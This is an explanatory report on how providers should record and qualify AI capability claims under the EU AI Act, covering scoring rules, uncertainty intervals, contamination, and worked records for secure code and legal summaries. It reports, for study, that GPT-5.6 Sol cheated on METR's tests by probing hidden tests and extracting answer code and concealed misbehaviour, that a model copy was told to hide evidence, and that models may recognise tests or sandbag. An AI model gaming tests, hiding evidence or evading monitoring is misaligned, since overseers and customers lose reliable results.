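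OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that favour its models, but it used these settings in its own products, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

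Smaller changes to the testing software usually matter less. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new testing software. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software, and METR suspects that the old software's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. The effect was small, but a provider that changes its testing software between two model versions could mistake the effect for progress or decline in the model.

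The Code's examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, and more computing time per task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reporting with the Code's elicitation requirement. The reported methods include flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and, in CBRN tests, "pass@5" results, which allow five attempts. The Code also says testers need enough time, and gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

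### The scoring rule

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what happens when the scoring rule is in doubt. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. The 50% time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

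| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

Leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. That is why the middle interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

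The right way to score cheating depends on what the result is meant to show. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that only passes its tests is no use. Someone assessing cyber offence might count it as success, since breaking into the test uses the skill being assessed. A provider can serve both by reporting the result under each rule, as METR did. It should also quote the instructions given to the model, because METR believes the wording can affect how often models cheat.

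Refusals cause a similar problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails the rest. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 50% if the provider leaves them out and 60% if they count as successes. The highest figure is a sensible upper estimate for a dangerous skill but would mislead a customer. Martino Lena calls OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that the Code lets providers make such choices without identifying them as value judgements.

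The rule also has to state the number of attempts, since a model allowed several is more likely to succeed at least once. A pass@5 figure is suitable for assessing misuse by an attacker who can check which attempt worked, but not for assessing reliability for a user who will act on the first answer.

For open-ended tasks, the entry should describe how graders marked the answers and include any rubric, or marking guide, they used. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, separates multiple-choice tests from tasks with many acceptable answers, for which evaluators often use a rubric. If people did the marking, the provider should also state how often two graders agreed and whether they knew which model had produced the answer.

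### Human and earlier-model baselines

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how others do on the same tasks. Human baselines need almost as much description as the model's own result. For example, ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, while OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures are compatible because the first measures whether people can solve the environments at all, and the second measures how efficiently a typical person did so.

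ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, still needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

An entry should record who took part in the human baseline, how many there were, what tools and time they had, and whether the baseline includes those who failed. It should also record where human performance wasn't measured. METR's new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. These long tasks matter most for current models, so the models' time horizons depend heavily on estimates.

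Comparing the model with an earlier one is cheaper and often more useful for applying the Act, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Both models need the same tasks, harness and scoring rule. If the earlier model is no longer available, the provider should say so and avoid comparing its old score with a score from a new test.

### The result and its uncertainty

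A test uses a sample of all the tasks in a category, so another sample would give a slightly different score. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, p is 0.6 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. If it solves 300 of 500 tasks, the margin is about 4 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so ten times as many tasks reduce it only by a factor of about three.

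The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For 98 successes in 100, it gives a range from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that most statistical software includes, gives 93.0% to 99.4%.

With no failures at all, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong. The provider should ask how high the failure rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

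(1 − f)^100 = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.03

If a model completes 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after a set of runs with no failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A provider therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000.

Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty less than adding new ones. Suppose a provider runs 50 tasks ten times each and reports 300 successes in 500 runs. If the model always solves 30 of the tasks and never solves the other 20, the repetitions add no information about how it would perform on new tasks, and the margin of error is still 14 percentage points. METR accounts for this by randomly resampling its results many times, at the level of task families, tasks and runs, and recalculating the horizon each time.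 The spread of those horizons gives the interval.

A provider that tests two versions of a model on the same tasks should compare the results task by task. If the old version solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 70, treating the results as separate samples gives an improvement of 10 points with a margin of error of 13, so the new version may be no better. But if the new version solved 12 tasks that the old one failed, and failed only two that the old one solved, comparing task by task reduces the margin to about 7 points, and the improvement is probably real.

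The entry must also state the reliability level. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave the model a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest it had recorded. At 80% reliability, the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A customer who read only the first figure might give the model a four-hour task without realising that it fails at tasks of that length about half the time.

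METR assumes that the success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the two figures would imply a time horizon of about two minutes at 95% reliability. This is an extrapolation, so a provider whose customers need that reliability should measure the horizon directly.

Adding more long tasks to the suite made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise. The 95% interval narrowed from 110 to 1,268 minutes to 170 to 729 minutes, and the estimate itself rose slightly to 320 minutes. METR still calls such intervals very wide.

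These intervals don't show whether a particular answer is right. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) argues that models should report their confidence in each answer. One common way to estimate that confidence is to train about five copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. The paper points out that this could push a provider over the compute threshold. Five training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider might therefore avoid a useful safety feature to stay out of the systemic-risk class.

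### Known failures and conditions not tested

Because a success rate doesn't describe the failures, the entry should list the main kinds of failure, how often each occurred, what seemed to trigger it and how easily a user could detect it. For example, a user will notice if a model that reads company accounts leaves an answer blank, but may not notice if it reports last year's profit as this year's.

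The entry should also include failures that concern conduct more than skill, even if they are rare. Besides the cheating, METR reports that Sol concealed misbehaviour and that OpenAI's own incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. The Code requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed list.

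A provider can't list every untested condition, but it can list those that customers or attackers are likely to encounter. For the company accounts, these might be scanned pages, other languages and reports that correct earlier ones. ARC Prize does this well by stating that its own benchmark has fixed rules and closed goals and does not represent real-world complexity. METR likewise says that its testing of Sol focused on capabilities, not alignment (whether the model does what people intend). The provider should write "not tested" in the entry where that is the case, because readers may take a blank to mean that there was no problem.

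### "Cannot" and "did not in this test"

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails every attempt may still be able to do it. A provider that sees no successes in 100 attempts at a dangerous task has shown only that the success rate is probably below 3% under those conditions. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who can keep trying has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts.

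When a model fails a task, the default wording should be that it "did not in this test" complete it. To support a stronger claim, the provider first needs to read the failed runs and separate real failures from refusals, software faults and exhausted budgets. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have engineers for this, since bugs and refusals can make a model look weaker than it is. The provider can then give the model more time, better tools, hints or some fine-tuning. If the score keeps rising with each improvement, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. If it stays near zero despite all of them, the provider can fairly claim that "we found no sign of this ability under strong elicitation". "Cannot" is safe only when there is an independent reason, such as the model having no way to receive images.

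Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. A model that saw the test questions in training may remember answers it couldn't work out, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Two precautions in the Code are keeping test data separate from training data and respecting "canary strings", unique markers that let developers find test files and exclude them. The Code also forbids signatories from training on material from independent external evaluators' tests without permission.

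Hidden questions are a stronger precaution. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, says the organisers report leading scores only on tasks they have not made public. A provider can also check for contamination by comparing scores on public and hidden tasks. If a model solves 80 of 100 public tasks and 60 of 100 hidden ones, the gap is 20 points with a margin of error of about 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

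However, the hidden tasks might be harder. To check this, the provider can give both sets to people or to a model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared. If their scores show the same gap, memorization is probably not the cause.

Test recognition is harder to deal with. A model that realises it is being tested might hide an ability or behave better than usual, and the Code counts such deliberate underperformance as deception. METR observed that Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but did not conclude that Sol had hidden any abilities. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour. It would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot check for this,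 because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

An entry can still record some useful evidence:

- whether the evaluators could read the model's full reasoning
- in how many runs the model mentioned a test, and whether its results differed in those runs
- whether its behaviour changed when evaluators made the task more realistic
- whether a little fine-tuning produced a sudden jump in performance, which would suggest that the model already had the ability

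None of this is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and its written reasoning may become a less reliable guide over time. Martino Lena reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. Results from ordinary use after release are therefore an important check, particularly on claims about how a model tends to behave.

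### What safety benchmarks add

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far measure skill, whereas safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour, for example by asking a model for dangerous instructions. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines whether safety benchmarks could help identify models with systemic risk. It is another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies and refers to the third draft of the Code, not the final version.

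Vanschoren concludes that capability benchmarks are not enough, because a very capable model need not be dangerous and a less capable one may still have harmful tendencies. He recommends a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with harmful behaviour in safety tests. But he finds that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some risks. Benchmarks for cybersecurity are fairly mature, while those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to talk another AI into transferring money, which is weak evidence about an AI's effect on people. He cites a survey that includes 144 safety evaluations, but many are very narrow, and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

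He therefore wants public support for better benchmarks, standard procedures and an expert group that keeps them up to date. To limit costs, every model would first undergo a cheap capability test. Those that did well or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to targeted safety tests. Human experts would still have to attack the models in ways that a fixed test can't cover. The Joint Research Centre (2025) reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks, so these doubts extend beyond safety tests.

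His two main proposals partly conflict. The dual trigger should catch dangerous models whatever their general ability, but the first test would exempt most weak models before anyone examined them for cyber or biological risks. Only warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or an intended high-risk use, would prevent the exemption. The proposals also face a legal difficulty because Article 51(1)(a) concerns capabilities. Harmful behaviour would probably have to count through designation, where Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider benchmarks and other evaluations.

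Safety benchmarks are better evidence of danger than of safety. AILuminate, for instance, measures how well a model resists harmful requests in 12 categories, and Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time. The provider should record such failures as real weaknesses. A pass shows that the model refused the requests tested, but it may still be able to fulfil them. The provider should therefore use the results to support claims about safeguards and tendencies, and test the underlying ability separately with the safeguards off.

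### When the claim lapses

Each entry should end with the events that would make its claim unreliable. The Code gives several examples for the Model Report as a whole:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- changes in how people use the model or build it into products
- serious incidents or near misses, including with similar models
- better test methods, or evidence that an old test was a poor guide to real use

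The ARC-AGI-3 results show why new tools belong on this list. Keeping Astra's reasoning between requests and condensing its conversations raised its score by 36 points or more without any change to the model. A claim that Astra "fails at long tasks" should therefore lapse when the provider introduces such a feature.

If the provider changes the model deliberately, the Code requires a new assessment and an updated report before the changed version goes on the market. For a signatory's most capable models, it also requires an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

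That last exception lets a provider rely partly on earlier work. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, must not score more than negligibly higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Small tests can't show that the benchmark condition is met. If both models solve 30 of 50 tasks and the provider treats the results as separate samples, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the new model could be considerably more capable. A provider that wants to reuse a claim should test on several hundred tasks or compare the two models task by task, and should drop the claim if the result is still unclear.

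## Two worked records: secure code for critical systems and summaries of legal histories

Results from 2025 and 2026 studies fill in most of an entry for each of the two running examples. The secure code entry covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the legal histories entry covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the studies describe these models' results in the most detail. Both developers have since released stronger models. The figures come from the studies or from simple calculations based on them, except where marked "invented".

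### Narrowing the claim about code

The claim that a model "writes secure code for critical systems" is too broad to test. An engineer may ask a model to write new code, repair a known flaw or review code for unknown ones, and a model's success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others. The programming language matters too. C leaves memory management to the programmer, so C programs can have flaws that Python programs mostly avoid. Even a single power company's critical software ranges from the program that opens a circuit breaker to the server that controls who may log in.

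The claim also has to define "secure". Tests can't establish that a program has no vulnerabilities, only that it resists the attacks someone tried.

Many studies test code with static analysis, in which a tool looks for suspicious patterns without running the program. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on secure code generation, warns that such a tool can pass a program that an attacker could still exploit. Better benchmarks run the program through two hidden sets of tests. Functional tests check whether it does what the user asked, and security tests attack it. The main score is the share of all tasks on which the program passes both sets, since a program that does nothing would still pass the security tests.

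### Working code and secure code

*BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) had models write the server side of web applications from scratch, in 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a working program in 62% of tasks. On average, the researchers could exploit around half of each model's working programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) tested models on existing software. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 feature requests for open-source Python projects. A human developer originally wrote each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again.

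Using a harness called SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of the requests, but its code also passed the security tests for only 11.8% of them. Nearly four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. One of the vulnerable solutions, a password check for the popular web framework Django, returned immediately when a password was missing or unusable, so an attacker could use the difference in response time to discover which usernames exist.

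*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in the position of a developer who was about to introduce a vulnerability. It started from 4,993 known vulnerabilities, but only 105 tasks passed its checks. The best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench) by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gives the most detailed results. It turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages. For each vulnerability, the agent has to fill in a function in one task, write a whole file in another, and rebuild a larger part of the project in a third. The instructions describe only what the software should do. Across six leading models, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but at most 25.1% also passed the security tests. The best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

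| Benchmark | Tasks | Best rate of working code | Best rate of working and secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 web back ends | 62% | Attackers could exploit about half of the working programs |
| SusVibes | 186 Python features | 57.0% | 12.9% |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 changes to existing software | Not given here | 23.8% |
| LSCBench | 450 tasks in seven languages | 91.3% | 25.1% |

The two best rates on SusVibes belong to different models, with Gemini 3 Pro achieving the 12.9%. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so the table can't show how fast secure coding is improving. But all the benchmarks show that passing functional tests is poor evidence that code is secure.

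The scores don't show that models write less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues, for example, chose features that a developer had already got wrong, so the first human attempt would have scored zero. A fair comparison would need new developers to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

Models do far better on short, self-contained exercises. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on CWEval, a set of 119 small programming tasks in five languages. They gave the model descriptions of likely weaknesses and had it test and repair its own code. Its first answer was both functional and secure 92.1% of the time. Anthropic's coding tool, running the same model with a security-focused prompt, reached about 87%.

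Program length probably doesn't explain most of the difference between these results and those on LSCBench, because in Wu and colleagues' study, agents wrote code that was both working and secure at the same or a higher rate when they had to write more. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the vulnerable design around it. They also chose difficult vulnerabilities and left security out of the instructions. An entry that cited only CWEval would therefore give a customer with a large, old codebase far too much confidence.

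### Weaknesses that a reminder doesn't fix

The overall rate hides large differences between types of weakness. These are the rates of working and secure code on LSCBench:

| Weakness | GPT-5.6 Sol | All six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 31% | 34% |
| Injection, where input runs as a command | 29% | 24% |
| Unsafe file paths and uploads | 28% | 24% |
| Access control | 25% | 18% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 24% | 19% |
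| Input validation | 21% | 15% |
| Server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server contact an address of the attacker's choice | 5% | 2% |
| Exposure of information | 0% | 1% |

Wu and colleagues attribute this to what the programmer has to know. Careful programmers check array limits without being told, but they can't tell from a feature description which data the company wants to keep private. Similarly, if the specification for a critical system doesn't state who may open a circuit breaker, a model has to guess. This suggests that an engineer should write such rules into the request rather than rely on a general instruction to be careful.

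A general instruction to write secure code still helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked barely changed. Its results on server-side request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest.

Security instructions can also make programs worse. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the share of its code that was both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell slightly. When they asked it to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share that worked fell by seven percentage points. Al Mamun and Uddin describe an overcautious program that blocked an attack on a web header but also rejected valid lists of languages.

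Patir and colleagues tested models on 6,382 questions about secure programming and found that the models understood the principles well but often failed to apply them. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, and a high score on such a quiz wouldn't belong in this entry as evidence of secure coding.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied what the models did while they worked. On tasks that both models completed, the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the hidden security problem. Training that included security planning and testing improved the smaller model, even on types of weakness absent from its training data. The original comparison showed only a correlation, but the training results suggest that these habits matter.

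### From software to physical equipment

None of these benchmarks tests whether a program can safely run a machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by running each program in a simulated plant that responds to its commands. The programs are written for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that read sensors and operate motors, conveyors and other equipment.

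The researchers tested 100 synthetic tasks under 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases and about the same share of the medium ones, but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. The researchers scored safety separately. On hard tasks involving movement, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran.

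Running a program can reveal faults that a check of the code alone could easily miss. For example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if gripping takes longer than expected, the lift rises without the workpiece. In 37% of the GPT-5.5 cases where the program passed a basic check of its format and connections, it still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

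Safety in this study means avoiding accidents, and the programs weren't tested against attacks. LSCBench includes attacks but doesn't simulate industrial equipment. Together, they show that models have trouble writing code that avoids accidents and code that resists attacks, but neither measures how well a model can write industrial control software that withstands an attacker. The simulated plant also leaves out contact forces and mechanical deformation, so a program that works in the simulation might still fail on a real machine.

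### The record for secure code

The claim below covers only C, which is common in low-level software, and only the writing of new code.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the request doesn't mention security, the model writes C code that works and resists the tested attack in about one task in three |
| Tasks covered | The 69 C tasks in LSCBench, October 2026, based on 23 publicly known vulnerabilities, nearly all of them memory errors |
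| Model version and safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol; the study doesn't describe its safeguards, which were presumably those that customers get |
| Elicitation | OpenAI's Codex software, version 0.154.0; highest reasoning effort; up to 500 turns; no internet access or human help |
| Scoring rule | One attempt, which must pass both the functional and the security tests; missing results count as failures |
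| Baseline | Qwen3.8-Max 36%, Claude Fable 5 33%, Kimi K3 26%; no human baseline |
| Result with uncertainty | 33%, or 23 of 69 tasks, with a margin of 11 to 19 percentage points |
| Known failures | Often reproduces vulnerable code from memory and occasionally loosens a strict check |
| Conditions not tested | Industrial controllers, attacks outside the tests, repair and review of existing code |
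| Lapse | A new model version or harness, further security training, leaked test tasks, or evidence that the tests miss real flaws |

The uncertainty is a range because the three tasks for each vulnerability are related. The margin would be 11 points if all 69 tasks were independent, and 19 points if the three tasks for a vulnerability always gave the same result, since there would then be only 23 independent observations. A model that scores 36% is therefore not clearly better than Sol at writing secure C.

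The same caution applies to the overall ranking. Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks and Sol for 111, a difference of less than half a percentage point. *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard from the security company Endor Labs, suggests allowing for two to three percentage points of uncertainty in benchmark scores, based on repeated runs of 20 tasks.

The entry should also give the results across all seven languages. Of Sol's programs, 89.1% passed the functional tests, and 24.7% passed both the functional and security tests. If a customer had accepted every program that passed the functional tests, 72% of the accepted programs would have been vulnerable.

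Contamination usually raises a benchmark score, but here it may lower the score, because a model that remembers the original code may also copy its vulnerability. The score fairly reflects the risk when the model works on old open-source code, but it may be too pessimistic about entirely new projects.

A provider should also disclose that the Qwen team at Alibaba helped create LSCBench and used one of the tested models, Qwen3.8-Max, to write tests and instructions. Security experts reviewed the material, and Qwen's score was in the middle of the field, so there is no obvious sign of bias, but an independent repetition would still be useful.

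Even a much better benchmark score would not show that a particular program is secure. Operators need evidence about the software they will install, including how it behaves with their own equipment and access rules. The score can help them decide how much review of that software to plan for.

### What also belongs under cyber offence

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* tests agents on 25 systems with three types of task: detecting, exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities. These task types are a useful way to divide the results between the two entries.

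| Task | Secure-code entry | Cyber-offence entry |
|---|---|---|
| Write new code | Yes | Only if the model also writes attacks to test it |
| Repair a known flaw | Yes | Yes, if the model has to work out how to exploit the flaw |
| Find unknown flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Write a working exploit | No | Yes |

The provider can't simply copy a result from one entry to the other, because the two entries may need different safeguard settings and different numbers of attempts. Sol's cyber-offence entry would also include its failure in every run of the Zero Energy simulation.

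Training a model to write more secure code may also make it better at attacking software. Wang and colleagues trained their model to write security tests that distinguish a vulnerable program from a safe one, and such tests often contain an input that makes an attack work. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the training made the model a better attacker, so a provider that uses a similar method should repeat its cyber-offence tests afterwards.

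### Summaries of long case files

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 American civil-rights cases. The case files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, with 20 cases at each of five lengths. One file of 14 documents was about as long as five novels. Most of the cases began in 2025, which reduced the chance that the models had seen them in training.

Legal experts at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse had already written summaries of the cases, each of which typically takes one to four hours to write. The researchers compared the model's summary of each case with the expert's, using a checklist of 26 items such as the parties, the filing date, the remedies the claimant wanted and the terms of any settlement.

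The two main measures are recall, the share of the expert's details that the model included, and precision, the share of the model's details that matched the expert's. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 55.3% and a precision of 66.6%. If an expert included 20 details, the model would on average include about 11 of them.

A detail lowers Gemini's precision if it is false, or if it is correct but the expert chose to leave it out. The precision figure therefore doesn't show that Gemini invented a third of its details. Dou and colleagues conclude that omission is a bigger problem than invention, and the results support this.

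Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name, both simple facts, but only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for the three items about settlements. A lawyer who spot-checked only the names and dates would judge the summary far too favourably.

Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and Gemini's account of the terms was incomplete in all eight. With so few cases, this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 31%. A provider would need many more completed cases to measure the rate well.

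Longer files also made the summaries worse. On the checklist measure that combines precision and recall, Gemini's score fell by about 10% from the shortest cases to the longest, and GPT-4.1's fell from 57.9 to 47.3. Both models can accept a million tokens at once, so a model's documented maximum input size is a poor guide to how much of a file it will use.

Some omissions may occur because the models' summaries are too short. For the longest cases, experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. The researchers also had models read the files in small sections and update a checklist after each one. Recall was an average of 28 points higher with this method than in the five leading models' summaries. But errors from earlier sections tended to remain on the list, so a developer that uses this method needs a way to correct them.

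### How lawyers grade the summaries

Legal experts wrote the reference summaries in this study, and another AI model graded the model summaries by extracting and comparing details. To check the automatic grading, the researchers collected 160 hours of human annotations and compared the details people extracted with those extracted by five candidate graders. The best grader scored 72.2 out of 100, so the study's absolute scores are less certain than the decimal places imply.

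In *BriefMe* (2025), an author with legal training examined 30 summaries of text from legal briefs that Llama 3.1 70B had written and an automatic grader had scored poorly. Some could have been acceptable without added information that was wrong or missing from the source. Memorised training data didn't seem to explain these additions, because they also appeared in summaries of briefs published after the model's training ended. Since the review covered only low-scoring summaries, it can't show how often such errors occur in general.

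*Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) notes that expert grading is feasible only for small parts of a dataset and that common automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, are inadequate for generated text. Repeating the American study with 100 cases in each of the 27 EU member states would take 2,700 to 10,800 hours just to write the reference summaries, at one to four hours per case.

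Invented rulings need a separate test because Dou and colleagues' main measures count false details together with true ones that the expert left out, and the *BriefMe* review doesn't provide a representative rate. A provider should extract every ruling its model cites and check whether the ruling exists, appears in the case file and supports the statement it is cited for.

In an invented example, a provider checks 1,200 citations and finds three that don't exist. The error rate is 0.25%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.09% to 0.73%. If each summary contained ten citations, about one summary in 40 would cite a nonexistent ruling at the measured rate. The provider should therefore report the rate per summary as well as per citation, because the lawyer reads a whole summary.

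### The record for legal histories

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's summary of a US civil-rights case includes about 55% of the checklist details in an expert's summary |
| Tasks covered | 100 case files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens; 83 of the cases began in 2025 |
| Model version and safeguards | Gemini 2.5 Pro; safeguards not described |
| Elicitation | A prompt that asked for a narrative summary and defined the 26 checklist items |
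| Scoring rule | Match with the expert's details, with half credit for some partial matches; an AI grader made the comparison |
| Baseline | Combined checklist scores of 54.7 for GPT-5 and 53.8 for GPT-4.1; expert summaries set the standard |
| Result with uncertainty | Recall 55.3%, precision 66.6%, combined score 59.1; calculating an interval requires the results for each case |
| Known failures | Omits settlement details and loses accuracy on longer files |
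| Conditions not tested | EU courts, other languages, the history of legislation, how often readers check the summary |
| Lapse | A new model version, a different way of processing the file, a change in the type of case, or new documents in the case |

The claim applies to summarising the course of a lawsuit, which is a different task from summarising the history of a statute. For a statute, the model must apply each amendment to the text in force at the time and notice when each change takes effect. Missing one amendment could make every later paragraph of the summary wrong, whereas missing a settlement leaves a case summary incomplete. A provider that advertises both uses should therefore create a second entry for statutes.

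Language and jurisdiction also limit the claim. A Greek judgment may be structured differently from an American one and use terms with no exact English equivalent, so good results on English-language civil-rights cases are little evidence that a model can summarise a Greek tax dispute.

Every summary also needs a date, because an accurate account of a case file can become misleading when a higher court overturns the decision. The study of Indian case law lists outdated legal principles as an unsolved problem. The provider should tell users the date of the last document in the file and whether the system searches for later decisions.

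### High-risk systems and models with systemic risk

A legal summary tool used by a court may be a high-risk AI system, because the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law. This classification is separate from whether the model inside the tool carries systemic risk.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk, and the provider must assess that purpose before the system reaches the market. A system remains high-risk even if a judge checks the result, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that status. If several AI systems work together for a high-risk purpose, the draft treats them as one system.

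| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the Act classifies | A finished system | A general-purpose model |
| Main question | What is its intended purpose? | Does it match the most advanced models, or has the Commission designated it? |
| Main responsibility | The system's provider, with some duties for the organisation that uses it | The model's provider |
| Effect of human review or safeguards on classification | Human review makes no difference | The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for removal |
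| When the main duties apply | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Since 2 August 2025, with longer for older models |

A court tool built on DeepSeek-V3, which is below the compute threshold, could be high-risk even if the model is never classified as having systemic risk. A tool that writes advertisements could use Llama 3.1 405B, which the Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities, without becoming high-risk. A court tool built on Llama 3.1 405B could fall under both the rules for high-risk systems and the rules for models with systemic risk.

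Article 6(3) exempts certain Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider might argue that its court summary tool qualifies because it merely prepares the file for a judge. That argument would be reasonable for software that sorts documents by date, but it is much weaker for a tool that determines which facts and rulings the judge sees first, because the judge may never notice what the summary omits.

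The purpose also matters for software in critical infrastructure. An AI system that acts as a safety component in operating an electricity network can be high-risk under Annex III. A coding assistant doesn't become high-risk just because an engineer uses it to write ordinary software for that network. The finished program may not be an AI system, although other safety and cybersecurity laws may apply. This leaves a gap if the operator relies heavily on unreviewed code, and makes the model provider's information about vulnerabilities especially useful.

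### What different readers can learn

A company that builds on the models can use both records to decide where to add checks. Functional tests are not enough to show that code is secure. Using a second model might help. At least one of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working and secure solution for 162 of the 450 LSCBench tasks (36%), compared with 25% for the better model alone. But the company would still need a way to tell which solution was secure. For legal summaries, it could have the model search for settlements and later rulings, and send those parts of the file to a lawyer.

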